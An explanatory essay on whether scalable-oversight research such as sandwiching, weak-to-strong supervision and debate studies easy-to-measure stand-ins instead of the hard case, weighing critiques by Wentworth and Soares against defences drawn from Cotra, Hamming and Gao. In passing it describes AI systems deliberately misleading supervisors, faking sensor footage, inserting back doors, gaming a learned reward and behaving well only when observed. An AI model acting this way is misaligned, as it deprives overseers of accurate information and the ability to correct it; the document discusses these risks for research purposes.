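# Streetlighting in the Choice of Empirical Oversight Research Problems

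## What oversight research studies and what the streetlight charge claims

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that a human or weaker AI supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Most experiments use present-day models and questions with known answers, and researchers hope to learn from them how to supervise later systems that outperform every available expert. Critics accuse the field of *streetlighting*, or choosing a research problem because it is easy to study, whether or not studying it would answer the question that matters. Defenders reply that no field advances without feedback from experiments.

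### Supervision beyond what the supervisor can check

Developers often train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works as long as people prefer the better answer. When they cannot tell which is better, they prefer whichever looks better, and the model learns to produce answers that look good.

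*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal of scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. The supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques. It has to be reliable even when the model knows important things that its supervisors do not, and even when it deliberately misleads them.

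Models already write a lot of code, for example, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that they will write millions of lines too complicated for people to understand. An engineer can read every line of a hundred-line change, but has to rely on tests to review a million lines, and tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A fault elsewhere, whether a mistake or a back door, gets through. If the developer also uses the engineer's approval as a training signal, training rewards the model for the faulty program. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem in research written by AI systems, where training for human approval would concentrate the errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

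Superhuman skill alone does not create this difficulty. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody needs to judge each move because the final win or loss provides a precise training signal. Health advice has no comparable final result to train on. The dispute centres on the *hard case*, which is overseeing a system when its supervisors cannot detect its errors and no answer key exists.

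Whether an advanced AI system is itself trustworthy is a question of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Developers have to measure something else, such as the system's answers on an honesty test or signals from inside the network, and then judge, again without an answer key, how much they can infer from the measurement about the system's conduct elsewhere.

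### Why experiments need stand-ins

An experiment on an oversight method has to produce a score, which is how often the supervisor's verdicts match the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answers. In the hard case, nobody has the correct answers. An experimenter who had them could check the system directly, and the case would no longer be hard. Every scored experiment therefore studies a *stand-in* for the hard case, a task or model that researchers can measure today.

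Experimenters usually build one by making the supervisor artificially ignorant, withholding answers that they themselves know. Three designs do this in different ways.

*Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed, tests whether non-experts helped by a model can match experts. In her example, people without medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model. In Bowman and colleagues' version, they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature, and experts evaluate the result only at the end.

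*Weak-to-strong supervision* trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model stands in for a system far more capable than humans. Researchers score the method by performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully supervised strong model that weak supervision closes.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, who chooses an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that the method succeeds only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Experimenters can look for that advantage on questions whose answers they already know.

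In all three designs, researchers eventually mean to do without the answer key. Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching research as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. In the outer loop, experts compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert correction, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. This is necessary because in the hard case no experts are available to run the outer loop. A good score on one task is a small step towards that aim. Bowman and colleagues also concede that present systems differ in many important ways from the future systems that worry them most, and that oversight techniques applied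 to present systems are often "both unnecessary and cumbersome".

### The drunk under the streetlight

In the best-known version of the joke, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk replies that he lost them in the park, but he is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

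The drunk may be a later addition to the joke. *Joke*, a posting on a linguists' mailing list, reproduces a version that the Boy Scouts of America published in 1932, in which a Mr Snoop hunts for a five-dollar bill one block away from where he lost it. A 1945 joke dictionary includes a version with the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. In an undated Persian tale, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

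Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the philosophy of science with *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He called it the principle of the drunkard's search. He criticised the philosophy of science in which he had trained for concentrating on tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning (he later gave the generalisation "all crows are black" as an example) and staying remote from what scientists do. He thought the same habit spoiled a good deal of work in behavioural science. He paired the principle with what he called the law of the instrument, which says that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding. The linguist Noam Chomsky has told the same joke without reproach, to describe how science operates, since scientists can look only where there is light.

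The drunk in the joke knows that his keys are in the park, but nobody knows in advance where a solution to the hard case of oversight lies, or whether work on measurable problems leads towards it. A critic who calls an experiment streetlighting is making a claim about where the solution lies, and has to argue for it.

### Three claims within the charge

People who accuse oversight research of streetlighting may mean that researchers choose their problems for the wrong reason, that the results will not transfer, or that the work crowds out something better. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

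The *choice* claim is that measurability, not importance, decides what researchers study. Anthropic was unusually open about one such choice. It gave a group of AI agents weak-to-strong supervision as a research problem, and explained that it had deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective measure of success, unlike most alignment problems, which are much messier. Its second reason was that better weak-to-strong methods might later help train AI systems to evaluate work on "fuzzier" tasks, which lack clear criteria of success. Measurability and expected usefulness both clearly influenced the choice, but the explanation does not show which mattered more.

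The use of stand-ins is not evidence for the choice claim, because even a researcher who cared only about importance would need them, since nobody can score the hard case. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research on AI capabilities, where developers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment, the corresponding signal would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and researchers do not have that signal. To support the choice claim, a critic has to show that researchers pass over the stand-ins closest to the hard case, or questions that no experiment can yet address, in favour of work that quickly yields a number. Counts of papers and projects bear on this, as do accounts of incentives, such as John Wentworth's argument that people who pick easy problems have results to show and so remain in the field.

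The *relevance* claim is that results on measurable problems do not carry over to the hard case. To establish it, a critic has to examine an experiment for a *disanalogy*, a difference between the stand-in and the hard case that may keep results from carrying over; counting papers is not enough. Recchia and colleagues did this with Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people who could talk to an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than either the people or the assistant alone. In the original data, and again in a replication, assisted participants were significantly less likely to answer a factual question correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. That pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. A team using this strategy can outperform both the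 person and the model without the person catching any of the model's errors. Its advantage comes from what the person knows and the model does not, so it shrinks as models learn more.

This is good evidence that a positive result can come from something that would be missing in the hard case, but it does not prove that the participants did no real checking. The analysis was exploratory, and harder questions may have caused both the longer conversations and the wrong answers. It also covers only one experiment, and the relevance claim could be true of some stand-ins and false of others. A critic who wants to apply the claim to the whole field has to find differences from the hard case that many designs share.

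No experiment can test the relevance claim directly, since the test would need the ground truth that the hard case lacks. Cotra addressed this problem in an appendix, asking how anyone would verify success once a model surpassed all humans at a task such as picking stocks. She started by assuming continuity. Suppose a technique had let less capable people reproduce the judgements of more capable ones, in several domains and at several levels of ability, without ever drawing on the experts' knowledge. She saw no particular reason why it would stop working when models went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

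Much of the experimental programme rests on that assumption, which is most plausible for small steps. It is less plausible for a system far more capable than its supervisors, or for one that has learned to behave well only when observed. Cotra herself was very uncertain how relevant such near-term work would be to that last danger. Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment lacks the safe feedback loop that shows other sciences when such an assumption is wrong. An experiment can expose a mistaken extrapolation in physics, but in alignment the contrary evidence might be the behaviour of a misaligned system already in use.

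The *displacement* claim is that measurable work takes people, money or caution away from the hard case. This is difficult to establish from a list of what happened, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Cotra expected the experimental work to bring more people into the field. She thought a good software engineer could retrain in machine learning within six to twelve months and start contributing to projects, whereas conceptual research often requires a particular inspiration or taste. If she was right, many of the people who run oversight experiments would never have made headway on the hard case by other means, and their experiments took little away from it.

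Oversight research could also make AI developers less cautious. Cotra granted that exciting demonstrations are much more likely than written arguments to spur investment in AI, and that her proposal could produce them. The essay *What just happened?* goes further. It claims that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm helped the three leading companies push towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety. That charge is against alignment research in general. To apply it to oversight experiments, a critic would have to show that these experiments gave the companies techniques they could use, or reassurance they would otherwise have lacked. Reassurance could do harm even if every experiment were sound, because a developer that reads too much into good scores may deploy a system it should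 have held back.

### Why tractability alone is no fault

The choice claim could be entirely true of a healthy field. Suppose oversight researchers worked only on problems with a clear score, their methods also worked in the hard case, and nobody neglected other necessary work as a result. Choosing problems this way would then have done no harm and would probably have saved time.

4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) offers a defence of this sort from physics. It reports that researchers in the writer's field spend most of their time on a theory that they know cannot describe the real world. It argues that this is more reasonable than the drunk's behaviour because scientists build technology. The space of all theories of gravity is much too vast to search at random, so a proper search needs new ideas, new mathematics or new equipment, and work on a tractable theory can supply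 them. The post accepts that scientists sometimes fool themselves by working on an easy problem when only solving a harder one would help, which in the terms used here is a mistake about relevance.

Choosing problems by tractability becomes a fault when one of the other claims also holds. If results do not carry over, researchers can accumulate good scores for years without getting closer to supervising the systems they set out to supervise. If measurable work displaces other work, the field can suffer even where results do carry over, because some necessary problems may have no good stand-in. Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible example, which is working out how far different pieces of evidence for an AI system's safety support one another. A safety judgement will draw on many pieces of evidence, and their uncertainties will be correlated because the studies share assumptions and methods.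 In their view, existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good solution to this problem, and a long series of successful experiments on single questions would not provide one.

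## The case that the field studies what is easy to measure

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, made the best-known case for the streetlight charge in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He posted it in December 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish and criticise one another's work. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster, but he had given up that hope because he thought the field had mostly settled on the wrong problems. In his view, the large majority of AI safety researchers were working on what was easy and neglecting the problems that plausibly stood in the way of humanity's survival.

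Wentworth does not try to prove this. He says a proper proof would have to answer every researcher's own account of why their work matters, and would take hundreds of pages. He refers doubters to earlier posts, some of them his own, and spends most of this one explaining how a field could end up in this state. He therefore argues for the choice claim but assumes the relevance claim.

### How a field can lose its hard problems

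Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each joins a training programme or gets a small grant.

Alice spends a few months working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its supervisors cannot check for themselves. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. She might instead have continued until she burned out or her funders noticed she had produced nothing.

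Bob spends the same months on debate. He has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck in alignment. But funders reward what they can see, and they can easily see that Bob has produced something, while it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

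The field loses the person who was working on the harder problem even if everyone in this story is sensible and honest. Alice judges her own progress correctly, and a funder who stopped paying her would be right that she had no results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 researchers start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. During each grant, a researcher has a 0.8 chance of a visible result on the easy problem and a 0.1 chance on the hard one. Funders renew a grant with probability 0.9 if there is a visible result and 0.3 if there is none. The chance of getting through one round is then:

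- Easy problem: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- Hard problem: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

| Rounds completed | Expected number still on the easy problem | Expected number still on the hard problem | Share on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 78 | 36 | 32% |
| 2 | 60.8 | 13.0 | 18% |
| 3 | 47.5 | 4.7 | 9% |

The funders in this example apply the same rule to everyone and have no preference for easy problems. The result depends heavily on how often they renew grants that have produced nothing visible. If they renewed 60% of those grants instead of 30%, about 30% of the remaining researchers would be working on the hard problem after three rounds. If they ignored visible results altogether, the split would stay even. Finding out how patient real funders are would require looking at their actual grant rules.

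The calculation does not include the value of either problem. The share falls to 9% whether the hard problem is the key to human survival or a dead end. A critic who found this skew in the real field would have good reason to suspect a filter, but would not yet have shown that anyone was working on the wrong thing. Wentworth concedes in a parenthesis that under his model the easy things may well be the right ones to focus on.

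The model weakens one possible defence of easy work, which is that many people do it. If a field would fill up with easy work whatever its value, then the number of colleagues doing such work gives Bob little evidence that it is valuable.

The filter would also do the most damage to long inquiries. One commenter on the post pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. With the invented numbers, a researcher with nothing visible to show in three successive rounds has a 2.7% chance of keeping their funding throughout. Another commenter saw no easy remedy, because funders have trouble deciding whom to support when good work is hard to recognize for years. A researcher two years from a breakthrough can have the same record as one who will never make one.

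A skew in the choice of problems can also have causes other than measurability. A commenter who had received support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered theoretical work on alignment, blamed part of the skew on MIRI itself. The commenter argued that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that sort was doomed, and that MIRI's extreme pessimism gave anyone who believed it little reason to keep working on the hard problems.

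### Turning back at the first difficulty

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged their work. He calls the cause "flinching away" and illustrates it with a third imaginary researcher, Carol.

Carol is starting to study ELK when she notices the problem of sensor tampering. People observe what an AI system does through cameras, logs and other instruments, which a capable system might interfere with. For example, a system guarding a building could fake its own camera footage, so that the owners see an undisturbed building whether or not anything is missing. In extreme cases, tampering makes a failure undetectable, so researchers cannot correct it, penalise it in training, or confirm that a proposed solution works.

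Carol briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. She sees no place to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

Her reasons come afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that an easier version will still bring useful progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems themselves. Most often, according to Wentworth, she does not think about the gap at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He thinks it is unimportant which rationalisation she uses, since someone argued out of one will promptly find another.

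Flinching would add to the effect of selection. In the calculation above, if half of the 100 people who would have started on the hard problem began with the easy one instead, the share working on the hard problem after three rounds would drop from 9% to about 3%.

A researcher with good reasons would say many of the same things as Carol. One researcher, who co-wrote a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, gave such reasons in a comment on another critique, Nate Soares's survey of alignment plans. The commenter did not see the hard part of alignment clearly and feared that tackling it head-on too early would produce work that missed the point. The commenter therefore preferred to study several related questions and return to the central one from time to time. This could be a flinch followed by a rationalisation, as in Wentworth's model, or a sensible plan for a problem that nobody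 has yet stated properly. The researcher's stated reasons cannot settle which it is. Better evidence would be whether they return to the central question, and whether they drop an easier project once someone shows them that its results will not carry over.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made the same objection in the comments with a parody. He invented a physicist turned alignment researcher called John, who needs to justify his own programme's lack of empirical grounding and so prefers to dismiss other people's work provocatively rather than engage with it carefully. The parody is no more evidence about Wentworth's motives than the story of Carol is about anyone else's, because such stories can fit almost any researcher on any side.

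Wentworth's claim about recruitment is easier to check. He blames the flinching largely on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he says bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks making any progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because people who know a lot of applied mathematics can borrow tools that worked elsewhere. He proposes recruiting such people and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present field.

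A critical reviewer wrote under the article that Wentworth was wrong about several verifiable matters, including the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment, but gave no figures. A physics doctoral student commented that the only lead they had found was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like a good way to end up doing streetlight research. This is one person's impression, but the student has the kind of training that Wentworth wants to attract.

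### Which theory of risk a laboratory adopts

Wentworth applies selection to ideas as well as people. He imagines Sam, the head of an AI laboratory, who wants to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Sam also needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover, or perhaps because he is sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations. He consults two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very difficult and that nobody should race to build AGI. Paul's theory, read generously, sometimes permits racing. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the laboratory is more favourable to racing than anything Paul believes. The names match those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on AI risk,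 though Wentworth jokes that he chose them for no particular reason.

He offers no documents or testimony that any laboratory chose its theory in this way, but the general point is plausible without them. A company that intends to build advanced AI can hardly adopt a theory that implies it should stop, so laboratories will mostly endorse theories that allow them to continue. Even the critical reviewer agreed that people at laboratories have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

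Scalable oversight fits this pattern, because a company has less reason to hold back from building more capable systems if people can use AI to keep supervising them. Outsiders therefore have a reason to discount a company's enthusiasm for oversight research as evidence that scalable oversight works, although its convenience for the company is not evidence that it fails.

### Plans that would not survive a sudden gain in ability

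*How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), one of the posts Wentworth refers readers to, takes up the relevance claim and examines much of the field's work plan by plan. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote it with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger.

Soares asks whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help to direct an AI system that had gone through what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to extend far beyond anything in its training, and that its alignment will not extend with them. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but they invented birth control once they became capable enough.

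He thinks few of them would. He counts about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that attack part of the problem. One more might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations: Wentworth's own research on whether different minds naturally form the same concepts. Sufficiently ambitious interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might be another. Two others could improve safety slightly if someone else solved the main problem. He thinks at least nine either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it.

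ELK is one of the nine. The plan Soares has in mind trains a second component to read out what the main system knows, so that training can correct a dangerous thought as soon as it appears. He objects that the system's new abilities might not come from training, just as humans accumulated much of their knowledge in culture rather than in genes. In that case, further training might not easily correct the faults that came with those abilities. The system might also begin to think in concepts that the second component cannot interpret. If that component became capable enough to keep up, its developers would have to make sure that it still reported honestly, so they would face the original problem again.

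Wentworth and Soares agree that the field is searching in the wrong place, but they do not fully agree on where it should search. ELK is the hard problem in Wentworth's story, and Alice is right to find it difficult, while Soares lists it among the plans that miss the hard part. The two positions are partly compatible. Wentworth says that Carol reaches the core of ELK only when she stops relying on her sensors, so a person can work on ELK without addressing what makes it hard.

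The survey also includes a clear dispute over a measurable stand-in. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were studying how an AI system should extend a concept to situations unlike those in its training, had published a test that used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word, so an image classifier could have learned to use either. In other pictures, which had no labels, the two conflicted, for example with "sad" written on a smiling face. A good algorithm would detect that both rules fitted the labelled pictures and prompt a person to say which one was intended.

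Armstrong defended the choice of such a narrow problem. After many years in the area, he and his colleagues had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that further theoretical insight would come from practical experiments. Soares thought the technique was worth having but did not see how it would help anyone direct a system whose abilities had outgrown its training. Bensinger worried that success with image classifiers would give the field a false sense of progress. He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

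The exchange is more useful than the tally because it contains a specific disanalogy. The classifier has a fixed task and could easily follow the right rule once someone identified it, whereas Soares doubts that anyone can make a much more capable system follow a chosen rule at all. A researcher who disagrees can answer him by explaining how the lesson from the classifier would carry over to such a system.

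Soares says that he made up most of the survey's dialogues, showed only a few to the people they portray, and is probably misrepresenting some of the plans. His claim that most of the field's working hours are not spent trying to solve the central problem is based on an overall impression rather than a count. He also mentions that MIRI funds, or has offered to fund, nearly every researcher he thinks is working on that problem, so its grants and his judgments reflect much the same opinion. The plans he discusses do not include debate or sandwiching, so the survey is relevant to them only if his objections apply to oversight methods generally.

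Soares's verdicts also depend on his expectation of a sharp left turn. An imaginary opponent in the survey, loosely modelled on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, tells him that he is awfully confident about it. Someone who thinks the turn is unlikely has a good reason to work on other problems, and is not streetlighting by doing so. Present experiments will not settle the disagreement, because Soares does not expect much more evidence before the turn. For example, he denies that his theory predicts any special difficulty in getting language models to answer ethical questions.

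### Whether popular work can still lead somewhere

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, gave Wentworth the most substantial reply in the thread. He was sympathetic to the view that most "prosaic" alignment work, which deals with AI systems built by current methods, is streetlighting, but he objected to the conclusion that the whole field had gone wrong. He argued that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway.

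Gao also argued that progress on a hard problem can come from work that does not seem to address it directly. He recalled older specialists in language processing and computer vision who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and had made no progress towards real understanding. Many of them still held this view well into the era of the GPT models, when it had become very hard to defend.

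Wentworth accepted that 90% of the work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also spreads best. He partly accepted that progress can be indirect, but thought one can often see that a project is not leading to the hard problem by any route. He proposed testing work by asking whether it would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict.

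Gao answered that in AI capabilities research, too, the popular work was for a long time not the work that succeeded. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves with model size, data and computing power, and even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. On this evidence, a field can reward the wrong papers for years and still advance. The comparison is imperfect, though, because scaling researchers could prove their critics wrong by building larger models that visibly performed better. Researchers have no such way to prove that an oversight method works on systems nobody can check, so a good method could stay neglected, or a bad one popular, for much longer.

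Gao and Wentworth nearly agreed about interpretability. Gao thought it might be a first step towards a general solution or a dead end, and that GPT-2 had looked similarly uncertain when it was new. Wentworth said most interpretability research was poor, but the pressures on it did not seem too bad. He thought it would plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if humanity had about ten times as much time as he expected.

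They disagreed about a list of other research areas that Gao considered plausibly good, which included scalable oversight. Wentworth called this work useless in practice for aligning systems much smarter than humans. His test of generality explains what he means but does not establish that he is right. To establish this for debate, he would have to name a disanalogy, such as a far more capable debater, that would take away the advantage of truthful arguments.

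Another commenter thought he had claimed too much about debate and ELK from the start. This commenter wrote that theory can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but the known objections to debate and ELK do not do so, and a combination of several imperfect methods might still work. People may give up at the first apparent difficulty and then report that trial and error does not work. If this is right, Alice may have left too early, and it is still unclear whether Bob has made any progress.

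The critical reviewer doubted that the argument was about evidence. This reviewer thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that most of the post read like a complaint from someone who prefers physics-style theory and dislikes the average researcher's taste. Another reviewer found the accounts of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but disagreed with Wentworth's assumption that alignment research should aim directly at one big problem. This second reviewer thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great work without trying to solve that problem.

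## The case that progress needs measurable problems

Someone can accept everything Wentworth says about funding and flinching and still think that most researchers are working on the right problems. Four arguments support that view. A problem is worth working on only when somebody has a way to approach it. Without feedback, researchers in a field cannot tell good ideas from bad ones. The next systems that people will have to supervise are only somewhat more capable than their supervisors, and they may help supervise later systems. When time and money are limited, it makes sense to consider how easy a problem is to solve.

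### Problems that nobody can attack yet

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know why so few scientists make significant contributions. In *You and Your Research* (1986), he described joining the chemists' table at lunch and asking what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important. After that, he had to find other people to eat with.

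The story sounds like a charge of streetlighting, but Hamming considered a problem important only when someone had a reasonable way to approach it. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he said. He named time travel, teleportation and antigravity as the three outstanding problems in physics, in the sense that a solution would guarantee a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, and he thought that was right because nobody knew how to attack them.

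Hamming held that a problem is important only if researchers have a reasonable way to attack it, which rules out antigravity. Supervising a deceptive system far more capable than any human may currently fail the same test. Debate passes because researchers know how to set one up, score the judge's verdicts and change the rules. Wentworth's Alice was following Hamming's advice when she left ELK after finding she was getting nowhere.

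Bob would find the rest of Hamming's advice less comfortable. Hamming also complained that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that he does not expect to be important or to lead to important ones. He said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. Hamming reserved Friday afternoons, about 10% of his time, for the large questions in his field. A debate researcher who followed this advice would know which hard problem the experiments were meant to help with, and would change course if a better approach to it appeared.

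Someone also has to find a way to attack the problem. Hamming described how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, got stuck trying to construct a good code for sending messages. Shannon asked what the average random code would do, proved that it would be as good as anyone could want, and concluded that at least one good code must exist. He found this approach because he had started working on the problem before he knew how to solve it.

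Hamming drew his lessons from biographies and from colleagues he admired, and he did not count the people who had the same habits and failed. His physics examples also differ from oversight in that antigravity can go unsolved for centuries without hurting anyone, whereas AI companies are building more capable systems whether or not anybody knows how to supervise them. If nobody knows how to attack the hard case, a researcher may have good reason to work on something else, but developers also have reason to be careful.

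### What researchers learn from trying

A common argument against working on AI safety is that good work is hard without feedback loops, in which researchers try a method, see whether it worked and correct it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, described this argument in the Alignment Newsletter's *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3* and said the most obvious way to get such a loop is to try to align strong models now, as practice for aligning later ones.

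Shah was summarising Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to work on "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models with more knowledge of a particular subject than some group of people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to have learned enough medicine to give better advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra saw getting the better advice out of it as a small version of the long-term problem. Engineers make much of their progress by building and improving prototypes, and she wanted alignment researchers to work more like that.

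Her main example was an OpenAI project led by Paul Christiano, which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The team trained a second model to predict which summaries people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. The resulting summaries were better than those the posts' authors had written. But when the team pushed the first model too hard towards a high predicted rating, it produced strange summaries, some repetitive or offensive. To counter this, the team penalised summaries that strayed too far from human examples. A theorist could have predicted that an imperfect reward would eventually cause trouble, but by running the experiment the team found out what the trouble looked like and could try a remedy.

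Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, commenting on a draft of Cotra's proposal, said that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well. If ideas about oversight fail as often, researchers badly need a way to sort them. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and a test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that do not. The chance that an idea works rises from 5% before testing to 17% after it passes one test, 46% after two and 77% after three. Researchers who can keep testing will therefore learn a lot, even though no single test is very informative.

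This depends on the tests being independent. If they all differ from the hard case in the same way, so that any idea that passes one will pass them all, three passes give no more evidence than one and the chance stays at 17%. A field can therefore run many experiments and get very little feedback about the hard case.

MIRI's replies to Cotra were friendlier than its reputation for pessimism might suggest. Yudkowsky agreed that practice on current models would make researchers more likely to encounter serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there was time to study the problems. He said he might have MIRI fund a proposal as good as the summarisation project if nobody else would. But he had reservations about applying pressure from outside to a system that nobody understands. GPT-3 obviously contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how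 to make the model use it, and Yudkowsky had more hope for research that addressed this directly.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, used the feedback argument against Cotra. He expected that a team building a useful medical adviser would spend most of its time on engineering specific to medicine, while a team just trying to get truthful answers out of GPT-3 could test many techniques quickly. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would attract people to errors that humans can already notice, when the interesting cases are where the model has more information than humans do. This partly convinced Hubinger, though he still worried about a lot of useless product engineering.

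A commenter on the published proposal thought the most likely failure was still a model whose work looks good to people without being good, and compared the problem to drawing up a contract. A business owner knows roughly what they want and a lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. The commenter argued that although people have faced this problem for centuries, an owner with legal training would still usually get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that work which merely looks good is a major danger and that researchers might need new concepts to solve the sandwiching problem, but she thought that attempting it could lead them to those concepts.

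### Supervising the next system first

Oversight researchers might not have to solve the most extreme version of the hard case. Cotra expected that developers who got as much help as possible from each generation of models would have better assistants when the next one arrived. These assistants could provide trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and help with research, including on alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* extends this reasoning to systems that already surpass humans. Developers who want to move safely to still more capable AI will probably need benefits from their existing systems, such as help aligning the next generation.

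Under this plan, humans only have to align AI systems up to the point where those systems can do much of the remaining work. Soares's sharp left turn would then be a problem for later researchers with better tools. Nobody following the plan intends to use debate with a vastly superhuman debater, though critics may be right that it would fail there.

The plan to have each generation of AI align the next works only if every step succeeds. If each step has a 95% chance of success, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time. At 99%, they all succeed about 90% of the time. The first step may also be harder than it looks, because an AI system that does alignment research has to report honestly on work that its users cannot fully check. If making such an assistant trustworthy requires solving the core problems, researchers cannot leave those problems for the assistant.

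Cotra assumed that oversight methods would keep working on models slightly more capable than the best humans, and Yudkowsky thought this assumption needed careful hedging. An experiment might work only because the model cannot yet understand human psychology in detail, or because training has put little pressure on it to find answers that people will like. The result might also depend on testing the model in the conditions it was trained in, whereas a much more capable system would change its surroundings. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiments and might be necessary for the result. The list would take perhaps a paragraph, and later developers would know from it what to check before relying on the method.

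Cotra also thought that full-scale treachery, in which a model behaves well until it can take power, would probably follow smaller episodes of the same kind. Researchers could look for situations where these smaller episodes are likely and study them. If she is right, researchers will get useful feedback about deception while mistakes are still tolerable, but they won't if the first model capable of serious deception can also hide it.

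### Tractability as ordinary prioritisation

People who choose problems partly by tractability usually think in terms of a problem's importance multiplied by the chance that their work will help to solve it. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem worth 100 units and a 1 in 10 chance of solving another worth 5 units. The expected values are 0.1 and 0.5, so the researcher should choose the second problem, even though the first is twenty times as important.

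When a problem is a stand-in for a harder one, the researcher also has to multiply its expected value by the chance that the result will carry over to the harder case. If the second problem is a stand-in with a 10% chance of carrying over, its expected value drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the first problem becomes the better choice. Critics and defenders of oversight experiments can accept this formula and still disagree about the chance of carrying over. Prioritisation therefore answers the choice claim but leaves the relevance claim unresolved.

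A measurable problem can still be hard. Cotra wanted researchers to look for models that were as difficult as possible to align. A company trying to make money would pick easy tasks and hire the best experts to supervise the model, whereas researchers who use sandwiching deliberately make supervision harder by keeping the experts out of it.

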